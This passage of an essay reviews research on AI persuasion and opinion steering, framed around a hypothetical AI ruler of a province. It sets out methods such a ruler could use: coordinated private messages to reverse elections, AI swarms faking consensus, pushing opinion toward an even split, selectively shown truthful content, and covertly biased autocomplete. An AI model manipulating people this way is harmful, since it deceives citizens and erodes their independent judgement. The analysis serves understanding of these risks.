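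CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* describes a study that gives some idea of how much true stories can matter. Researchers estimated how far different Facebook stories lowered people's intention to get vaccinated. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more persuasive per view, but far more people saw unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines, such as a report of a healthy young person who died after a dose. After accounting for views, the researchers estimated that the unflagged stories lowered intentions by 2.28 percentage points per user and the flagged ones by 0.05. Many of the unflagged stories came from reputable newspapers. Their effect depended heavily on how widely they spread, which the ruler would control in the province.

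### How to summarise them

Most people in the province will read a summary and not the reports. Web browsers already offer to summarise news articles for millions of users. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, checked 41,331 summaries that three browsers had produced from articles in 15 American news outlets. In the average summary, the source article supported 83% of the sentences and contradicted only 2.5%. When an article expressed anger, the summary toned it down 56% of the time, and the browsers almost never added anger that wasn't there.

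This is mostly good news about current tools, but the browsers toned down 41% of the articles that favoured Republicans and only 23% of those that criticised them. Xia and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from how the articles were written rather than from any preference in the tools. But readers couldn't easily notice such a gap, and a ruler could create one deliberately with text that was polite and factually correct. If the schoolteacher is angry because his children are thirsty, a summary that left out his anger would be accurate but easier to dismiss.

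In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on disputed health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms, and others had none. The summaries shifted attitudes by about 0.25 standard deviations toward their slant, and by more when placed at the top of the page than in the middle. Support for related policies shifted clearly only when the summary stressed harms.

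Wording also matters for the pilot schemes, because it can change people's starting beliefs. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) combines the two methods in one model, in which a sender first uses framing to shift the audience's starting belief and then designs the information the audience will receive. If a sympathetic description of the ruler's measures raised the public's starting belief from 30% to 40%, the ruler could win support 80% of the time instead of 60%. Dütting and colleagues tested their method on language models standing in for human readers, so it remains unclear how far framing could shift real people's starting beliefs.

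### What each person hears, and what they write back

The ruler can tell a farmer about the wells and a pensioner about her water bill. Tailoring messages this way may make them more convincing, and being able to answer objections in conversation gives an AI further advantages. But speaking to people separately also gives the ruler a power that doesn't depend on finding the right argument for each person.

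In the pilot example, the public knew only what the ruler published, but real citizens also know some things firsthand, such as the level of their own well. *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2019) studies a large election in which every voter has a little private information. If nobody interferes, the majority almost always chooses the policy it would have chosen had everyone known the facts, because the votes combine many pieces of information and individual errors cancel out. The paper shows that when the electorate is large enough, neither a public announcement nor private messages sent independently of each other can change this result. But a sender who coordinates the private messages can bring about any outcome, even the opposite of what informed voters would choose.

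In their method, the sender nearly always tells every voter truthfully which policy is better. On rare occasions, it sends almost everyone a useless message and tells a few people the reverse of the truth. Voters know this. Each of them reasons that her vote matters only if the election is nearly tied, which happens mainly when people are badly informed. So if her vote matters, her message is probably one of the reversed ones, and she votes for the other policy. If everyone reasons this way when all the messages are truthful, as they usually are, the worse policy wins.

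Few people think about their vote like this, and Heese and Lauermann prove only that such voting is one possible equilibrium, in which no voter could do better by changing only her own vote. They find that the method can still work when a large share of voters vote for what they think best. We should not expect an AI ruler to use this exact method, though. The more useful finding is that voters have some protection when everyone hears the same announcement, because what they know from their own lives can correct it. A ruler with a private channel to each citizen can get round that protection.

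The ruler can also steer what citizens write. Suppose a farmer starts to type that the plan is an insult to large families, and his writing assistant offers to finish the sentence with "may place an additional burden on some households". He accepts because it sounds more reasonable and saves time. His neighbours then read a milder objection than the one he had in mind. His own view may also become milder, since experiments with biased autocomplete have found that people's attitudes shift towards the suggestions. If thousands of people willingly accept similar suggestions, opposition to the plan will look half-hearted.

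### How large each camp appears

By now most people have some view of the water plan, and they want to know what others think. This is sensible, since others may have noticed something they missed, but it also gives the ruler another way to influence them.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) describes how someone could fake public agreement. An AI swarm is a group of AI agents that run accounts with lasting identities and memories. The agents pursue a common goal while varying their tone and content, adjust to people's reactions, and need little human oversight. Older networks of fake accounts posted the same text many times, which made them fairly easy to detect. A swarm could join a farmers' forum, a parents' group and a church page, write like a member of each, and gradually make it seem that people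 who otherwise disagree all support household rationing. Schroeder and colleagues call this *synthetic consensus*.

They argue that it works because people pay more attention to what their peers think than to evidence, and because a crowd's judgement is only valuable if its members judge independently. The arithmetic of the 20 reports shows how much independence matters. If each neighbour's honest opinion doubles the odds that the plan is fair, ten neighbours who judged separately would take a reader from even odds to 1,024 to 1. If one system wrote all ten opinions, they should count as one and take the reader no further than 2 to 1.

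Fake popularity is already in use. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes an October 2026 Bloomberg report that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of invented posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates before the US midterm elections. But high view counts don't show that anyone changed their mind. Schroeder and colleagues point out that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content from the 2016 campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI could remove some of the limits on that human-run operation, but they expect the harm from AI swarms to depend on how platforms are designed and what they reward.

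*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers varied the share of AI agents in human groups, without assigning the agents to mediate. The share affected how strongly the groups agreed, what they agreed on, and how much people felt the result was their own. But these effects did not simply grow as the share rose, so adding more agents doesn't necessarily produce more agreement. People also resisted contributions they took to be AI-generated. To an outsider, the resulting consensus could look like one the people had reached by themselves.

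Even if a benevolent ruler refuses to invent citizens because that would be lying, it can use selective truth by choosing which real citizens a reader sees, just as it can choose which reports she sees. If only 45% of the province supports household rationing, the ruler can still show any reader eight supporters and two opponents. All ten are real and mean what they write, but a reader who takes them as a fair sample of her neighbours will conclude that the teacher belongs to a small minority.

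### Where a ruler would want opinion to settle

A ruler that expects to govern for decades has to think about both how to win the current dispute and what it will want people to support later. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models this problem for a governing elite, which could be selfish or benevolent.

His model has two policies, and the elite can carry out the one it prefers only if at least half the public supports it. Circumstances change unpredictably, so the elite doesn't know which policy it will prefer next time. It can pay to shift opinion. The cost rises faster than the distance, so one large shift costs more than several small ones covering the same ground. After a shift, opinion stays where it is until someone pays to move it again.

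Suppose that 80% of the province supports household rationing, and the ruler agrees. If the ruler later comes to prefer rationing by person, it will have to lower that support by 30 points to get its way. If the effort required rises with the square of the distance, this takes nine times as much effort as a 10-point shift. The ruler may therefore benefit from bringing support down towards 50% now, even though it and the majority want the same thing. Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this position either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards an even split. A divided public protects the elite if its own preference changes, because it can then win a majority for either side with little effort.

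Kunievsky expects AI to increase polarisation where one elite governs alone, because cheaper persuasion leads that elite to move opinion towards an even split faster. Where two opposed elites take turns in power, each may instead try to build a majority so large that overturning it would cost the other more than it is worth, though this stops working once persuasion is cheap enough.

The model fits an AI ruler only in part. Such a ruler could impose its plan without majority support, so the incentive applies only if it has bound itself to govern by consent or would rather not use force. The insurance is also less useful as persuasion gets easier, and a ruler that could move opinion with almost no effort would hardly care where opinion stood in the meantime. Kunievsky leaves out the harm that division does to a society, which would give a benevolent ruler a reason to avoid it. He also measures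 polarisation only by how evenly people split, not by how much the two sides dislike each other.

Even with these limits, the model suggests that a society's settled convictions may not be safe from a ruler that can shift opinion by only ten points. If the ruler governs by consent and persuasion still takes effort, it has a reason to unsettle those convictions in advance, so that public opinion is closely divided on more of the disputes it later needs to win.

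## How persuasive is AI in conversation?

The larger the shifts in opinion the AI ruler can produce, the more of the province's disputes it could decide. In four large studies published between December 2025 and June 2026, researchers measured how far AI systems can move people who agree to discuss politics with them. They paid volunteers to hold a text conversation, usually just one, and asked for their views shortly before and after it. The results therefore mostly describe opinions minutes after a conversation, among people who chose to take part. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that the signs of AI persuasion are much weaker outside such experiments.

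Three of the four studies asked people to rate a candidate or a policy from 0 to 100, and measured the effect as the average number of points the conversation moved them. Someone who goes from 20 to 30 is still an opponent, so an average shift of ten points doesn't mean that ten people in a hundred changed sides. Whether a ruler would win a vote depends on how many people cross the middle, and only some of the results show that.

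### Voters in three countries

Voters are hard to persuade about presidential candidates because most formed a view of them long ago. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change their minds. About two months before the 2024 American election, 2,306 citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the two, chosen at random. The chatbot had instructions to be respectful and stick to facts. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the participants knew that it would try to persuade them.

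The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the larger shift was about four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, David Rand, a senior author, said that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the United States reported changing how they meant to vote.

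The largest shift was among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a state ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade. Both results suggest that people's opinions shift more when they have less information. If so, the water dispute is more like the ballot measure than the presidential race, because few people in the province would have had a settled view on groundwater before the wells ran low.

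When Lin and colleagues stopped the chatbot from using facts, it became far less persuasive. Most of the chatbots' factual claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. About a third of the American effect remained a month later (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

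### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

That study's comparison with advertising was indirect, because the figures for advertisements came from other experiments with other people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots and advertisements directly. In August 2025 they randomly assigned Americans to talk to a chatbot, watch a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, or watch something unrelated to politics. The chatbot and the video both argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents.

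Chen and colleagues counted how many people supported the policy afterwards, so a rise in their figures means that people changed sides. The video advertisement raised support by 13.5 points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. Grok 4, the weakest of the four chatbots, raised it by 18.8. On a second issue, the minimum wage, a technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers estimated the advertisement's effect from an earlier experiment of their own, adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants. They estimated that the advertisement raised support by 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

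This is good evidence that a conversation with a chatbot persuades people more than the video ads campaigns now pay for. It is weaker evidence that the chatbot is more skilled at persuasion. The typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words over seven turns, while a speaker gets through perhaps 150 in a one-minute video, so part of the difference may be that people who talked with the chatbot were given more of the case.

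### Size, training and tailoring

Much of the fear about AI persuasion has been that bigger models will become irresistible, or that they will learn each person's weak spots. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested both ideas, along with several others, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which *Science* published in the same week as Lin's paper. In three experiments, people in Britain argued with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but that figure has since been corrected. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, puts the number at more than 42,000.

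Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently equal in size but with different *post-training* (the further training that developers give a model to shape how it behaves), differed by 3.5 points. That is more than the researchers estimate a model would gain from a hundred times the computing power.

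Hackenburg and colleagues then post-trained models to persuade. Their most successful method used a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade its reader. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. On two open-source models, this added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3. It made a small model that can run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. Training the open-source models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations added almost nothing.

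The reply-picking method is a small working example of steering, and it needs no theory of why a reply works.

Tailoring added little to persuasion. Telling the model about the person it was talking to added 0.4 points on average, and no version of the technique added more than one point. An earlier and smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), had found no clear advantage for either tailored or interactive messages over a generic one. The larger experiments also found little benefit from tailoring, but they found that interaction helped. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% further than a 200-word message from the same model, and with GPT-4.5 it moved them 52% further.

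So knowing which argument would suit which reader may help the ruler less than one might expect. But the models in these experiments were given only a person's starting opinion, a short explanation of it, and at most nine facts such as age and party. A ruler that had answered someone's questions for ten years would know far more, and nobody has tested tailoring with that much information.

### Do more facts persuade?

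The amount of information made a clear difference. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Asking for plenty of facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods well regarded by campaigners did worse than that simple instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences without judging them. Across the different instructions, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion.

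Chen and colleagues used the same information instructions and found that they did not make the chatbots more persuasive overall. With the instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect on support for its side rose from 17.4 to 20.3 points, while GPT-5's fell from 20.4 to 11.0. Without them, GPT-5 often ended by urging people to take concrete action, such as phoning their state representative, and conversations with such appeals showed the largest shifts. This correlation doesn't establish that the appeals caused the shifts, since the chatbot may have made them to people who were already being persuaded. Conversations that relied on named sources and statistics showed no larger shifts than others.

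The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues had an AI rate the prominence of sources and numbers from one to five, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims. A chatbot that writes several hundred words of argument will probably make many checkable claims even if nobody asks it to. But the disagreement shows that telling a model to use more facts doesn't reliably make it more persuasive, and that at least one model could persuade better with a different approach.

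### Persuasion and accuracy

The factual claims an AI uses to persuade people can be false. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 466,769 claims with an AI fact-checker, whose scores closely tracked those of professionals, and it judged 81% of them accurate. Accuracy was lower in the more persuasive settings. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that a system combining the best model, training, instructions and tailoring would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they began as opponents. It would make about 22 claims per conversation instead of the usual six, and 30% of them would be inaccurate, up from 16%.

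One could read this as a sign that lies persuade, but a further test points the other way. The researchers told one model to make up information. It made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive for it. Rand's explanation in Scientific American is that a model pushed for more and more evidence eventually runs out of the accurate kind and starts inventing. On this account the errors are a by-product of the demand for volume. (Whether truth has any general advantage is a separate matter, and Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found no consistent sign of one.)

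If Rand is right that the trade-off comes from the limits of what present models know, a superintelligence might largely escape it. A system that had read every well log in the province could easily make 40 true claims in favor of household rationing. Checking those claims for accuracy would not protect people against a one-sided selection of facts.

### Against champion debaters

None of this shows how AI compares with a skilled persuader who is trying hard. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments designed to give human persuaders every opportunity to do well. They ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals and then chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes. Nobody told the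 participants whether the persuader was a human or one of several leading AI models. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The researchers first recruited ordinary members of the public as human persuaders. Then they ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 contestants and kept roughly the best tenth. They also hired professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers, and 56 competitive debaters. Every debater had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues everyone would argue about and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The best performers in each expert group could win up to £1,000.

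| Persuaders | How far they moved people (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top tournament contestants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI was more persuasive on average than every group. In the first two experiments, its average was also higher than the estimate for any individual persuader. The best of them, a coached debater, was four points below the AI.

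Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and look up what the AI would have said at any moment. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. They became about one point more persuasive, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The AI's lead over the debaters went from 6.0 points to 4.1, measured within each experiment rather than across all of them as in most of the table.

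The result most relevant to a vote is that 48% of people who started out opposed ended up in support after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% for different groups of human persuaders. Suppose again that the province stands at 55 to 45 against household rationing, and that each opponent has one such conversation. At these rates the AI would win over about 26 of the 55, and human persuaders between 13 and 19. Some people would have changed their answer anyway, so these figures somewhat overstate the persuaders' effect. Still, either kind of persuader could probably turn that defeat into a victory on the day if nobody argued the other side. The ruler's power to decide who hears whom could therefore matter more than its advantage in argument.

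### What happened when the AI slowed down

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words. The AI began answering in under a second and averaged 294 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI systems to the debaters' pace and length, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

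The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted one. Participants rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. These two ratings fell by nearly twice as much as ratings of how understood participants felt or how much they enjoyed the chat. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted almost 90% of the variation in how much people's opinions shifted. After the researchers accounted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was a human or a machine made no clear difference.

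So the AI's main advantage over the best human persuaders was that it could deliver more relevant information. These studies contain no sign that its rhetoric was irresistible, or that it exploited a psychological weakness only a machine can find. Per message, the AI was about as persuasive as a well-prepared champion debater, and most people keep their opinion after talking to one.

Making more claims also seems to bring diminishing returns. The slower AI made 12 claims instead of 37 and still had roughly 70% of the effect, a difference of about four points. If the pattern continued, another four points would take more than 100 claims, and few people would read that many. So a superintelligence could not get much further just by writing more. It would have to be more persuasive word for word. The models of early 2026 were not, but the experiment doesn't rule that out for later ones.

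The experiment can't completely separate the effects of length, delay and number of claims, because the speed limit changed all three at once. The human persuaders also couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for an answer, which may have slowed them more than real life would. The participants were all strangers to each other, and a friend or a family doctor might be more persuasive than a canvasser. So might a debater speaking in person.

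It is also unclear why more claims persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possibilities. Each claim may add a little weight of its own. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people may take the sheer number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The difference matters for the hollowing claim. In the first two cases, people respond to reasons, even if someone else selected them. In the third, they respond to the number of arguments, so the teacher's three good arguments would lose to 37 mediocre ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false also had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up, so they were apparently not checking much of what they read.

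### Donations, and what lasts

Changing an answer on a questionnaire takes little commitment, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence over the comparison group, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. The AI's instructions were to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

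Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that the sums were fractions of a pound and may be a poor guide to real giving. That seems fair, since giving away 21 pence more of a windfall is a much smaller commitment than signing up to a monthly payment, which is what a doorstep canvasser usually wants. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

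Most of the effects faded. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the contest with the debaters and canvassers, the researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated the policies they had discussed five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable influence on what they gave.

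A lasting shift of 1.9 points from a single chat of about 14 minutes is small, but it is more than most people would expect to remain after most of a year. Its persistence also counts against the suspicion that the AI persuaded people only because its long, instant replies left them no time to think of objections. Psychologists generally find that opinions adopted with little scrutiny fade faster, and the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the effect of human persuaders. A ruler that people consulted every day could renew the effect before it faded, but researchers have yet to test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or wear off.

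## How much do feeds and writing tools change opinions?

People in the province would argue with the AI ruler only when they chose to, but it would shape what they saw whenever they opened a feed, searched for something or let a program finish a sentence. This kind of influence gives the reader no argument to answer. Researchers have tested it on real social media accounts, mock search pages and custom-built word processors. Most of the shifts in opinion they found were smaller than those from a conversation with a persuasive AI, but the people affected rarely noticed them.

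### Turning X's algorithm on

In 2023 the social media platform X, formerly Twitter, let its users choose between two feeds. One showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The other, the default, used an algorithm to reorder those posts, hide some and add posts from accounts the user didn't follow. Working independently of X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. The 4,965 people who finished then answered questions about politics.

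About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, and the experiment switched some of them to the algorithmic one. Compared with similar users who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (25% compared with 20%), and 7.4 points less likely to have a favourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalties and their dislike of the other party didn't change.

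These results come from only 1,206 people. The effects seem to have been concentrated among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

The content of the feeds fits the direction of the shift. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one, while political activists wrote 22% and 27%. The share of conservative posts was also higher in the algorithmic feed, at 17% compared with 15%, and the share of liberal posts was higher by a smaller amount.

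None of this shows that anyone at X wanted to make users more conservative. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the platform. The algorithmic feed's posts also had almost five times as many likes, so the algorithm may just have picked popular posts. If so, the political effect was an unintended result of curation, but a ruler could produce at least the same effect on purpose.

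### Why turning it off changed nothing

The other three-quarters of the participants already used the algorithmic feed. Moving some of them to the chronological feed did not change their political opinions.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people followed. Users who were new to the algorithm began following conservative activists it had shown them. A chronological feed shows posts from every account a user follows, so it would keep showing those activists' posts after the algorithm was turned off. By the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was nine percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had never switched. The students in Beijing similarly kept reading foreign news after the quizzes ended.

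Another possible explanation is that people who had rejected X's default feed differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as a stronger wish to control what they see, and react differently to the same posts. But the explanation based on followed accounts also fits experiments in which people left Facebook altogether, losing the accounts as well as the algorithm. Leaving Facebook did reduce political polarisation in 2018.

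It also helps explain a well-known null result. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly. The experiment only switched the algorithm off, and the algorithm may have been influencing these users' choice of friends and pages for years, so the result does not show that feed algorithms have little effect on politics.

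The null result has other weaknesses. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) lists some that the researchers themselves raised. Three months may be too short, and the participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, so the algorithm had already selected the posts those friends passed on. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm during the study to make misinformation about voter fraud less visible. It estimates that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%. The algorithmic feed that Guess and colleagues used for comparison was therefore not Facebook's usual one.

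The effects may also have been too small to detect. In a related experiment, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) showed Facebook users about a third fewer posts from politically like-minded sources (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). They found no effect on eight measures of attitudes among 23,377 people, and could rule out shifts of 0.12 standard deviations (SD) or more. The political shifts on X were between 0.08 and 0.12 SD, so even a study that large could have missed effects of this size.

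Meta's 63 changes are a modest precedent for the AI ruler. The company reordered the news for what it considered a good reason, and the published study of its feed did not mention the changes.

### Moving posts without removing them

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in November 2025) reports the closest experiment to steering under formal freedom of speech. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users who identified with one of the two main parties installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to a language model. The model looked for posts that combined several hostile or undemocratic attitudes, such as contempt for the other party, support for political violence or opposition to compromise. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

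The experiment lasted ten days, and the researchers left the feeds unchanged for the first three. For some participants, the extension then moved an average of 85 hostile posts a day far down the feed, where people could still reach them by scrolling. The day after the experiment, these participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party 2.1 degrees higher on a 100-degree scale than a comparison group with unchanged feeds did. In a parallel experiment, the extension added about 11 hostile posts a day, taken from other participants' feeds, and warmth towards the opposing party fell by 2.5 degrees.

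About 74% of the participants said the extension made no difference to their experience of X. Others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made.

In the first of these experiments, everyone could still post and every post remained available. The researchers ordered the feed to influence readers' feelings, and most readers couldn't tell. The experiment differs from the AI ruler's steering because the participants had agreed to a study of their feeds, and because the researchers measured warmth towards a party rather than support for a policy. The estimate is also imprecise, since the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to four degrees.

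*The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on Reddit, a discussion site, in which 585 people looked at sets of ten posts in different orders and picked the ones they wanted to read. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that people would choose it by about 40%, though few of them mentioned position as a reason. Position made no clear difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought the post was. If this holds more widely, the ruler could reduce the number of people who read the schoolteacher's essay by putting it in ninth place, but this would not make the essay less convincing to those who did read it.

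*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested the longer-term effect of reordering feeds, following 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. It compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives meant to do some social good. One promoted posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable, another inserted reliable news, and a third showed liberals and conservatives saying things that people don't expect of them. Together, the five reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.03 SD. One component of that index, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one, narrowed by about 1.5 degrees.

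So six months of reordering feeds on three platforms had no larger effect than Piccardi and colleagues had found after a week on one. The comparison isn't exact, because the rankings promoted different posts and the extension worked only on desktop computers, not phones. Still, the result is evidence against estimating long-term effects by multiplying a short-term effect by the length of exposure. Stray and colleagues suspect that the effect had already leveled off.

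### Writing with a biased assistant

Unlike a feed, which influences what people read, a writing assistant can influence what they say. Earlier, a farmer in the province accepted a milder wording for his complaint about the water plan because it saved time. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether accepting such help also changes the writer's mind.

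*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardised tests. Some wrote without help. Others used an AI that the researchers had set to favour testing, which suggested the next couple of dozen words as they typed. They could accept these suggestions, and they ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote without help. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing unaided, and their attitudes moved less than those of the people who wrote with the AI.

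The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. This time the researchers had recorded the 1,097 participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person moved. People who wrote with the biased assistant shifted towards the position it favoured, while people who wrote alone did not.

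The comparison with the list suggests that composing a view affects people more than reading one. Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations. After writing that the plan "may place an additional burden on some households", the farmer may adjust his opinion to match his words because a mismatch is uncomfortable. He may instead read his own letter and infer that he can't be very angry. Or the milder wording may have made him think of milder considerations, which then come to mind when someone next asks for his view. In all three cases he treats the wording as his own, whereas a reader can attribute an argument to whoever wrote it.

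The experiments don't show which explanation is right. About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, but their attitudes shifted too, which complicates all the explanations. They may have leaned towards its position in their own wording, or seeing the suggestions while they were trying to think may have been enough to change their attitudes.

Most participants who had the biased assistant thought it was reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in opinion. Williams-Ceci found this surprising, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation. The difference may be that people can discard a claim once they know it is false, but can't work out from a general warning about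 bias which of their sentences they would have written differently without the assistant. The warning may also have come at the wrong time. In Enke's experiment, an on-screen reminder helped where knowing the rule beforehand often had not, and Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear next to the suggestions to work.

These results also matter for what Kant called the public use of reason, since authors now often write with software. If the AI ruler supplied that software, it could influence the essays meant to inform it of its mistakes, and announcing this influence might not reduce it.

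### Search results and AI summaries

In 2015 the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported experiments in which undecided voters used a mock search engine to read about candidates. The voters shifted towards whichever candidate the top results favoured, which the researchers called the search engine manipulation effect. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026) reviews later work and notes that attitudes can also shift when search results over-represent one viewpoint, or because of a "featured snippet", the short extract that a search engine displays in a box.

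An AI summary gives the system more control over what people read than a ranking does, because the system writes the text itself. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with slanted health summaries, the summaries that stressed benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the topic and on people who trusted AI in general. Both conditions would probably apply in the province, where most people know little about groundwater and a competent ruler would have earned a lot of trust.

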